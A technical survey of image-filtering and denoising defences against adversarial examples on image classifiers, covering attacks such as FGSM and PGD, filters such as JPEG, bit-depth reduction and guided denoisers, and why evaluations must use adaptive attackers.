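# Filtering and transformation layers as defences against adversarial examples, and why they do not explain them

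## Adversarial examples and the idea of a defensive filter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a neural network give a wrong output. Usually the input is a photograph, and the altered version looks unchanged to a person, but a network that recognised the original now labels it incorrectly. One family of defences puts a filter in front of the network, or between two of its layers, to weaken the change before it can affect the output. The filter can be an ordinary image operation, such as blurring or compression, or a large generative model that redraws the whole picture.

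Two groups described the problem in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they presented in 2013 and posted online four years later. A linear detector failed almost every time once the attacker had added 5 to 10 keywords to the file. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed the same weakness in deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". With changes too small to see, they made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the wider study of attacks on learning systems to 2004.

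### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier f is a function that takes an input x and returns a label. For an image, x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 entries. The classifier, a neural network, computes a probability for each class and returns the most probable one.

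The attacker adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ, and submits x + δ. There has to be a limit on δ, since an attacker with none could swap in a different picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that anyone who may shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image into the same flat grey. Researchers therefore set a budget ε and require that the size of δ stay within it. They measure size mostly in two ways:

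- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, max |δᵢ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change, √(Σ δᵢ²).

The most common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can move every value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3 per cent of the range. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe two images this close as visually identical. That may be a slight overstatement for large pictures, where someone looking for it can see faint grain in a smooth patch of sky.

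*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the other standard settings: 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a larger total change than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Under the ℓ2 budget, the attacker can shift one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can shift every value by 8/255, a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

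Real attackers don't have to keep their changes to an input within a fixed norm bound. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such bounds are a poor match for real threats. They still defend these bounds because they make claims testable and because a classifier that fails within a small bound will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

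### How an attack finds the perturbation

Random noise is a poor attack because an attacker needs to change the image in a particular direction, which the gradient provides. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51 per cent correctly. Adversarial changes with about one sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

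During training, a procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker turns this around, holding the weights fixed and changing the image so as to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, contains one slope per colour value: how fast the loss rises as that value goes up. For small changes,

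L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker may choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and +ε. The sum is largest when every δᵢ takes the full ε in the direction of its own slope. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The loss rises by roughly ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|. Each term is small, but there are thousands of them and they all add to the loss, whereas the contributions of random noise mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

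FGSM trusts the slope at x to hold across the whole budget, and often it does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and measures the slope afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. If a step takes a colour value outside the allowed range around its original value, the projection moves it back to the edge of that range. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, starting from a random point. To see how much the starting point mattered, they took ten test images and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that the region could still contain a rare perturbation with a higher loss.

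### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still labelled correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes that the result is an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. The paper reports that a network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78 per cent on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.

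Even in early work, a model could survive an attack without being robust. When Biggio and colleagues ran their basic gradient attack on neural networks, the networks seemed much more robust than the other detectors. This was because the gradient was almost zero for most malicious files, so the search made no progress. The search could progress once they added a term that made each file more like legitimate ones. Researchers now call it gradient masking when a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

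To make results comparable, the public leaderboard RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, only some of which need gradients. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks that outside researchers design for a particular model.

The main rival to filtering is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts:

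min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner part is an attack, the outer part is training. For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly, and repeats. The attack has to be a good one: with FGSM at large budgets, their networks learned to handle FGSM's own narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

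On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network reached 87.3 per cent on clean images, against 95.2 per cent for the same design with ordinary training. It scored 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8 per cent under 20 steps. Only the lowest of these three scores should be called the network's robust accuracy.

Robustness has improved slowly since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard has 93.6 per cent clean accuracy and 75.28 per cent robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is about six points below the 99.5 per cent reached by the best ordinary classifier. Filters are appealing partly because they might avoid this loss, since they can be added to an existing classifier without changing its weights.

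### What the attacker knows

A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the classifier's answers, but can still train a substitute network, compute adversarial examples for it and send them to the target. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, regard this transfer between networks as the reason black-box attacks remain a serious threat. Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer on handwritten digits. Images built to fool one network caused a 20.3 per cent error rate in another of a different size, while stronger random noise caused no errors. The PDF attack also remained nearly as effective when the attacker had only 100 sample files and the detector's labels for them.

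An unaware attacker has a full copy of the classifier f and can compute its exact gradients, but does not know that a filter is applied to images before they reach f. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), an early paper on image filters, calls this setting "grey-box".

An adaptive attacker knows both the classifier and the filter and designs the attack to work against the two together. If the filter makes random choices, this attacker knows their probabilities but not their outcomes. Recent papers usually use "white-box" to describe this attacker. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) gives the attacker access to the defence mechanism as well as the architecture, parameters and gradients.

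Carlini and colleagues argue that only the adaptive attacker gives a meaningful test. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except a small secret, such as a key, that its owner can easily replace. A filter's design is not such a secret. They consider resistance to an unaware attacker a bare minimum and no sign that a defence will hold up later.

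### The filter as part of the classifier

When a filter g works on the image, the defended classifier computes f(g(x)), or f∘g for short. Designers choose g so that g(x) stays close to x on ordinary images, since otherwise f would make mistakes on them. When the filter is inside the network, between the early layers f₁ and the later layers f₂ of f, the defended classifier computes f₂(g(f₁(x))). The attacker still controls only the image, but a change of at most 8/255 per colour value may have become much larger, or taken a quite different form, by the time it reaches an inner filter.

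In either position, the filter is meant to ensure that an altered image x + δ gets the same label that f gives to the clean x.

f∘g takes in an image and returns a label, so it is itself a classifier, and the definition of an adversarial example also applies to it. One must therefore ask whether any δ within the budget makes f(g(x + δ)) wrong. Even if g removes the δ that fooled f, another δ may still fool f∘g.

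A toy example with two pixels shows the difference. Let f compute the score 3x₁ − x₂ and output "cat" when the score exceeds some threshold. Let g be a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of the two. The image (0.3, 0.3) is not a cat, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. Before any attack, the image's score is 0.6 with or without the blur.

| Perturbation | Score from f alone | Score from f∘g |
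|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (+0.1, −0.1), the best attack on f | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| (+0.1, +0.1), the best attack on f∘g | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The blur completely removes the best attack on f, so an attacker who doesn't know about the blur fails. An adaptive attacker works out that f∘g is a new classifier with the score x₁ + x₂, and raises both pixels together. This attack still succeeds at a threshold of 0.7 but fails at 0.9, where an attack on f alone would have succeeded, so the filter does add robustness at the higher threshold.

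So the observation determines what a test has to examine, but it does not refute filters by itself. A claim of robustness covers every perturbation in the budget, while an experiment that crafts images against f and then passes them through g tries only one perturbation per image, chosen for a different classifier. Researchers have attacks that work through a filter, even one that has no usable gradient, and much of the disagreement is about how much robustness a defence keeps against these attacks.

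Whether a filter stops attacks is a separate question from why attacks on f exist at all. Evidence on the first question comes from attacking f∘g. A filter could in principle block every attack without answering the second, because adding g changes no weight in f, and each of the old adversarial examples works as before once the filter is removed. Liu and colleagues ask whether adversarial examples are neglected corner cases that a patch could fix or have deep roots in how models work. Salvatore and colleagues, writing in March 2026, still call the origins of the phenomenon mysterious and cite several competing theories. To choose among those theories, researchers have to examine which patterns f has learned from its training data and how it responds when those patterns change.

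## The case for filtering the image with simple operations

The simplest filters are ordinary image operations such as rounding colours, blurring, compressing and cropping. An adversarial perturbation has to be small, and an attack computes it for one exact arrangement of pixels, so an operation that slightly changes the arrangement may ruin the attack without people noticing much difference. Even saving the image can matter, because attacks usually search over continuous colour values and an image file stores whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that this rounding slightly weakened their adversarial examples, though they could always restore the attack by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

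Pictures also contain more information than a classifier needs. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) point out that people easily recognise most photographs in black and white, yet 24-bit colour gives every pixel about 16 million possible values. An attacker can exploit this surplus, and removing it should reduce the classifier's accuracy only slightly. The amount of surplus depends on the task. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that control simulated machines, reports that a plate, a table and a goal stay recognisable after compression. In another task, the filter may blur the thin pole that the model has to balance.

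Filters also need little computation and are easy to move from one model to another, whereas each new network needs its own adversarial training. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, timed rounding, blurring and JPEG compression at 0.02 to 0.74 milliseconds per image, compared with at least 390 milliseconds for the networks themselves. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack on models that look at a computer screen and choose where to click. Against an attacker who did not know about the filter, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate on one model from 75 per cent to below 21 per cent, but also lowered clean accuracy by five points.

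### Rounding the colours

Bit-depth reduction allows each colour value fewer levels. With values between 0 and 1 and b bits per value, the filter computes

g(x) = round((2ᵇ − 1) · x) / (2ᵇ − 1).

Three bits leave eight levels, about 36 steps apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Suppose an attacker raises two values by 8 steps each:

| Original value | Attacked value | Original after rounding | Attacked after rounding | Remaining change |
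|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 118 | 109.3 | 109.3 | 0 |
| 124 | 132 | 109.3 | 145.7 | 36.4 |

Rounding erases the change to the first value. The second value lies just below the threshold at 127.5, so the same change moves it to the next level, and rounding makes the change more than four times as large. If colour values were spread evenly, about 22 per cent of them would be close enough to a threshold to move to the next level. Each of those would change by 36.4 steps and the rest by none, so the average change would still be 8 steps.

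Rounding therefore helps most when an image has few pixel values near a threshold. Handwritten digits are nearly ideal, since almost every pixel is close to black or white. When Xu and colleagues reduced digits to one bit, accuracy rose from 0 to 100 per cent against one strong attack whose author did not know about the filter. At the opposite extreme, they describe a uniformly grey image, in which an attacker can set each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51 to produce any black-and-white picture after rounding. Photographs lie in between. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, explain that a photograph needs many closely spaced levels to stay recognisable, which leaves many pixels near a threshold.

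### Smoothing

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, where the weight of a neighbour at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). A larger σ gives a stronger blur. As in the earlier two-pixel example, opposite changes to neighbouring pixels largely cancel. The blur also softens object edges, which the classifier may need.

A median filter sorts the values in a small window and keeps the middle one. If nine pixels have values near 100 and the attacker pushes one of them to 255, that pixel becomes the largest of the nine and the median hardly changes. If the attacker raises all nine by 8 steps, the median also rises by 8. The filter should therefore work best against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. Xu and colleagues tested a 2 by 2 window against four such attacks on CIFAR-10, again with an attacker unaware of the filter. Accuracy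 under attack rose from 0 to between 76 and 88 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8 to 89.3 per cent.

### JPEG compression

JPEG relies on the limits of human sight. *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* (Das, 2017) describes its stages. The encoder first separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution, because people see fine colour detail poorly. It then splits the image into blocks, normally 8 by 8 pixels, and writes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns that range from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. This step is the discrete cosine transform, and the weights are its coefficients.

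Most of the loss comes in the next stage, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to a whole number. To reconstruct the block, the decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size and adds up the patterns. With a step size of 20, coefficients of 43 and 47 both return as 40, so a perturbation that changed 43 to 47 disappears. But coefficients of 49 and 53 return as 40 and 60. JPEG thus has the same weakness near thresholds as bit-depth reduction, but it rounds the coefficients of patterns instead of the values of single pixels, and it uses larger steps for finer patterns.

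JPEG discards detail that people cannot see, so Das expects it to discard adversarial perturbations too. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the benefit to the loss of fine detail. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, give a geometric reason. Most training photographs are JPEG files, so the set of all images that JPEG can produce contains the training data. A perturbation almost certainly moves an image out of that set, and compressing the image again moves it back, possibly to a point near the original.

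One test of JPEG compression used ImageNet images and FGSM, with an attacker unaware of the compression. Before the attack, the network gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of 1/255 reduced that label's probability to below 0.15, and JPEG brought it back to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, JPEG made almost no difference.

Another test bears on whether perturbations are fragile. Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, randomly shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. The shuffled changes were as large as the real ones, but the probability of the original label fell even further. Some property of JPEG other than the size of its changes must therefore have helped.

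### Cropping, smoothing by optimisation and quilting

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo and colleagues added three more elaborate filters. The first cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions for them. The network therefore receives every part of the perturbation at a different position and scale from those the attacker computed it for.

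Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the colour values and builds the smoothest image that still agrees with them. If x is the incoming image, the filter returns the image z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

M is 1 for each value it keeps and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first term therefore keeps z close to x at the chosen points. The total variation, TV(z), measures how much neighbouring rows and columns differ:

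TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i,:,k) − z(i−1,:,k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(:,j,k) − z(:,j−1,k)‖₂ ],

where i counts rows, j columns and k the three colours. The constant λ, which the paper sets to 0.03, fixes how much smoothness counts against agreement with x. The perturbation nearly vanishes from plain backgrounds, but textured areas lose some real detail as well.

Image quilting discards all of the attacker's pixels. The defender collects a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean training images. The filter replaces each patch of the incoming image with the most similar clean patch, or with one picked at random from the ten most similar. It then joins the patches where the seams are least visible. The attacker can only influence which clean patches the filter chooses.

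### The ImageNet experiments

Guo and colleagues tested five filters on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard image network that labels 76 per cent of clean test images correctly. They used four attacks: FGSM, an iterated version of it, DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest boundary between classes, and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which looks for a small change that is just enough to alter the label. They measured a perturbation by its length relative to the length of the image, up to about 0.08. For iterated FGSM, a value of 0.075 corresponds to a budget of about 8/255. In no experiment did the attacker know about the filter, but the training of the network and the attacker's access to it varied:

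| Training images | Network available to the attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | the one in use | crops: 40–60% correct; total variation and quilting: 30–40% |
| filtered | an ordinary ResNet-50 | quilting stopped 80–90% of attacks |
| filtered | the one in use | at most about 50% correct |

Without a filter, FGSM succeeded on 80 to 90 per cent of images and the other attacks on nearly all of them. Crops did best in the first experiment partly because the network's training had included random crops. With quilting, accuracy hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, but it was severely reduced on clean images.

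Most of the large apparent gain from training on filtered images in the second experiment probably came from the attacker having the wrong network. In the third setting, the attacker had the right one, and accuracy at a relative length of 0.06 was 31 to 48 per cent with total variation minimisation and 31 to 40 per cent with quilting, which is close to the result without retraining. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak in this setting.

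Guo and colleagues also compared their filters with a network that other researchers had trained on FGSM examples. That network classified 69 per cent of FGSM images correctly but only 2 per cent of DeepFool images, compared with 35 to 45 per cent for the filters. The comparison gave the filters an advantage, because the attacker knew everything about the other network but only part of the filtered system.

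The paper nevertheless argues that its best filters would also stop informed attackers. Attacks such as PGD need gradients, which an attacker can compute through a median filter. But quilting makes a discrete choice among patches, so a small change in a pixel either does nothing or swaps the whole patch, and total variation minimisation requires solving a new random problem for every image. Randomness should also make the search harder, because the perturbation has to work across the range of images the filter might produce. The paper reports no attack on the filter and classifier together to support this argument. Chen and colleagues report that filters of this kind soon failed against attackers who knew about them.

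### Feature squeezing

A filter can also help to detect an attack. Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier on the incoming image and on a filtered copy and compares the two lists of class probabilities:

score = Σ over classes of |p(x) − p(g(x))|.

The score ranges from 0 to 2. If filtering changes a clean image's probabilities from 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 to 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04, the score is 0.08. If filtering changes an attacked image's probabilities from 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the score is 1.6. The detector takes the highest score over several filters and rejects the image if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of clean images would exceed it.

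Against eleven attacks by someone unaware of the detector, it caught 98 per cent of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits, 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 86 per cent on ImageNet. It did much worse against FGSM, catching 21 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 43 per cent on ImageNet. The accuracy of single filters on ImageNet shows the same pattern (the last two columns are attacks by Carlini and Wagner's method):

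| Filter | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4-bit colour | 5% | 4% | 66% | 84% |
| 2 by 2 median | 22% | 28% | 75% | 81% |

Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM resists the filters because it makes larger changes to the image, but size cannot be the whole explanation. The average perturbation from iterated FGSM had an ℓ2 length of 1.41, against 1.31 for the ℓ∞ attack in the table, yet reducing the colour depth to 4 bits restored the correct label for only 4 per cent of the iterated FGSM examples, compared with 66 per cent of the ℓ∞ examples. Iterated FGSM keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and it left the network 99.7 per cent confident on average, compared with 90.3 per cent for the ℓ∞ attack. Filtering may therefore work best against attacks that do just enough to change the label, and an attacker can get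 around it by raising the loss further.

Xu and colleagues also tried an informed attack on the digit detector, using a method by He and colleagues that changes the label while keeping the detector's score below its threshold. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, the attack succeeded on 68 per cent of images, but many of the results looked plainly wrong to a person. When the experimenters clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel afterwards, the success rate fell to 1 per cent. An attack that searched within this limit from the start might do better.

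### Combinations of filters and noise

Recent work combines simple filters in the hope that each will catch what another misses. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, applies a median filter and then compresses the image with JPEG. Some networks save computation by skipping unimportant parts of an image, and *MOAT* defends them against attacks that make them process everything. On one such network, the three filters together reduced the attack's success from 60.6 to 7.5 per cent, while single filters left it at 15 to 32 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell by seven percentage points.

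The attacker in these tests knew the network but did not attack through the filters. Goyal and colleagues expect the combination to hinder informed attackers as well, but *GateDrain* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It tested a different pair, bit-depth reduction with a median filter, and an informed attack on a related system regained at least 99.8 per cent success.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) did test informed attackers. A bilateral filter is a Gaussian blur that gives less weight to neighbouring pixels of a different colour, so it smooths surfaces and keeps edges. An ideal filter shrinks every departure from a natural image, so the attacker must submit a larger perturbation to achieve the same effect. This defence fails if a thin region of adversarial examples reaches close to the original image. The paper explains that noise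 might then help, because it is likely to move an attacked image out of a thin region, though not out of a thick one.

They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each filter in place, which gives up the advantage of needing no retraining, and attacked filter and network together at about 8/255:

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Standard attack | Attack that averages over the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
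| JPEG | 70.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| bilateral | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| noise, then bilateral | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The two deterministic filters alone gave almost no protection against an informed attacker. The bilateral filter did add some protection when there was noise for it to remove. The last column may still overstate the protection, because that attack averaged only two noise samples at each step. A form of adversarial training that needs little compute reached 40.3 per cent against the same attack, compared with 30.8 per cent for the best filter combination in the paper.

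Stalder and colleagues then added noise and filters to networks with full adversarial training. For one network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 64.4 to 73.1 per cent, or to 70.9 per cent when the attack averaged over the noise, with no loss of clean accuracy. Their largest network scored 74.3 per cent, above the 73.7 per cent of the best earlier model in their comparison, but 73.0 per cent under the averaging attack. They suspect that gradient masking explains part of the benefit at large budgets, but the filters still improved accuracy against an attack they had built to get around it.

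### Networks for small devices

Phones and cameras often run compact networks that save computation by filtering each channel of the image separately before mixing the results. Mukta and colleagues tested whether simple filters protect such networks as well as they protect ResNet-50. They attacked 500 images with FGSM, then applied Gaussian blur, JPEG, a median filter, bit-depth reduction, resizing, or blur followed by JPEG. The attacker did not know about the filters. At the smallest perturbation size, the best filter restored the correct label for 52 per cent of images on ResNet-50, 26 per cent on the compact MobileNetV2 and 0.6 per cent on EfficientNetB0, another compact design.

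Mukta and colleagues blame the compact architecture for the EfficientNetB0 result, but the result may have another cause. The attack succeeded on every image at the smallest budget, and recovery did not vary with the size of the perturbation. The measured similarity between clean and attacked images was also constant at 4.56 decibels, a level that normally means two pictures have little in common. The researchers attribute that figure to the network's internal scaling of its input and exclude it from their comparison of image quality. A scaling error, which no filter could undo, could produce all three results.

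Contrary to another of Mukta and colleagues' arguments, filters that fail against FGSM, the weakest attack, can still work against stronger attacks when the attacker is unaware of the filters. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet tests on MobileNet, an earlier compact design of the same type, the filters rescued most images from Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks but few from FGSM.

Finally, Mukta and colleagues propose using the filters to detect attacks. On EfficientNetB0, the filters reduced clean accuracy by between 8 and 45 points and almost never restored the right label to an attacked image. They treat this difference between clean and attacked images as a signal of attack. But their proposed detector, like feature squeezing, rejects images whose predictions change under the filter, so with these accuracy losses it would reject many clean images. They did not measure how far the predictions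 for attacked images move, including from one wrong label to another, so it is unclear whether the detector would catch them.

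## The case for learned filters and filters inside the network

A blur or a JPEG encoder applies one rule to every picture, regardless of which features the classifier uses to recognise it. Designers can instead train a filter for a particular classifier, or place filters between the network's layers. The main reason to expect an improvement is that a perturbation too small to see in the image can grow as it passes through the network.

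Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured this growth on ImageNet photographs. If fₗ(x) is the output of layer l for the clean image x, and x′ is an altered copy, the relative change at that layer is

Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖.

By the classifier's top layer, adversarial perturbations had caused a much larger relative change than random noise. A filter can therefore remove most of a perturbation and still fail, because the classifier amplifies the rest. Liao and colleagues' first denoiser, a network trained to match the clean image pixel by pixel, failed in this way. With perturbations of up to 16 steps per colour value, it reduced the average distance to the clean image from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier labelled only 13.8 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 14.4 per cent without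 the denoiser.

### Training the denoiser on the classifier's features

The guided denoiser has the same design but a different training goal. It is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages, enlarges it again and carries fine detail directly across from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. Training adjusts the denoiser g to minimise

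L = ‖fₗ(g(x + δ)) − fₗ(x)‖₁,

the sum of absolute differences between the classifier's late features for the denoised image and for the clean one. The classifier's weights stay fixed. In the version that Liao and colleagues preferred, l is the layer of logits, the class scores from which the network computes its probabilities.

They trained it on 30,000 photographs, each attacked in seven ways. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations of 16 steps:

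| Defence | Clean images | Attacks computed on the undefended classifier | Attacks computed on a different network |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| denoiser trained on logits | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

Ensemble adversarial training uses adversarial examples computed on several networks. Neither this method nor the guided denoiser was tested against attacks computed for the defended system. On the attacks that were tested, the denoiser generalised well to a new network and new classes. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet that was not used in its training from 38.4 to 71.7 per cent. When Liao and colleagues left 250 of the 1,000 classes out of its training, it raised accuracy on those classes from 15.3 to 65.7 per cent.

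The denoised images differed more from the clean originals, in pixels, than the attacked images did. The denoiser's estimate of the attacker's perturbation followed the real one but overshot it. Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser also adds changes that favour the right label. So part of its success seems to depend on the same sensitivity to small changes that attackers exploit.

The method won the defence contest at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, beating 106 other teams. It scored 0.953 against 156 submitted attacks, and the runner-up scored 0.924. The winning entry averaged four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, but two had also been through ensemble adversarial training, so the score does not measure the denoiser alone. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, later retested the entry against the contest's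 five best attacks, counting an image as correct only if the system withstood all five. With perturbations of up to 32 steps, its accuracy was 0.04 per cent. Leaving out the two most damaging attacks raised this to 13.4 per cent.

Liao and colleagues called some of their tests "white-box" but noted that the attacker did not know about the denoiser. The denoiser is a differentiable network with no random parts, so an informed attacker can compute gradients through it and the classifier together. Athalye and Carlini did this with unmodified PGD in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). At a budget of only 4/255, they reduced accuracy to 0 and could make the system output any label they chose for every image.

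Feature matching is still in use. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) describes a small U-Net whose training loss combines the pixel distance with the angle between the features of the denoised and clean images. The U-Net trains on images with random noise instead of adversarial examples because it is meant to support a mathematical guarantee.

### Denoising blocks between the layers

Xie and colleagues moved the filter inside the network. They compared feature maps, the grids of values that a layer computes across an image. High values lay mostly on the object in clean images but also appeared over irrelevant background in attacked ones. They treat this extra activity as noise, though they found it hard to measure and they rely on pictures to show it.

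Their best filter uses non-local means, which averages each position with all the others in the map, giving more weight to similar ones:

yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ.

Here xᵢ is the list of values at position i, one for each channel of the layer, and C is the sum of the weights. The weight is w(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)/√d), where θ and φ are learned linear maps and d is the number of channels. The averaging reinforces patterns that recur across the image and tends to suppress isolated activity. A learned layer then mixes the channels of y, and the block adds the result to its input x, so the network can keep useful detail that the averaging removed.

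They put four such blocks into ResNet-152, one at the end of each main stage, and adversarially trained the whole network. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 levels and tried to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. Under 10 steps of PGD through the blocks, accuracy was 55.7 per cent, about twice the best earlier result of 27.9 per cent. But the same network without the blocks reached 52.5 per cent with the same training, so the blocks account for 3.2 points of the improvement. Most of the rest comes from better adversarial training and a different network. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 42.6 per cent with the blocks and 39.2 per cent without.

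This small gain appears to come from the filtering. Xie and colleagues also tested "null" blocks that kept the learned mixing layer but left out the filtering. These did worse than blocks with any of the filters they tried, including simple mean and median filters with the same number of parameters as the null blocks. The filtering blocks also raised the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network from 62.3 to 65.3 per cent, but made no clear difference to clean accuracy after ordinary training.

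The guided denoiser was trained on a fixed collection of attacked images. Here, each training step generated new attacks against the current network, including its filters, which probably explains much of the difference in how well the two defences withstood informed attackers. Training this way also removes the computational saving that made filters attractive. Adversarial training of ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, even without the blocks.

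Later designs try to be more selective about what they remove. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes modules that find and suppress the channels where non-robust features are concentrated. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Since suppressing such features also discards useful information, Kim and colleagues proposed a module that separates them and adjusts them instead. *DeepDefense* (2025) reports a similar problem with denoising layers, which produced low-contrast feature maps when placed early in a CIFAR-10 network. The paper interprets the low contrast as a loss of signal as well as noise.

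### Front ends modelled on the visual cortex

Another approach replaces the network's first layers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 image networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque monkeys. Networks whose features better predicted the neurons' responses tended to be more accurate under weak attacks (a correlation of 0.85).

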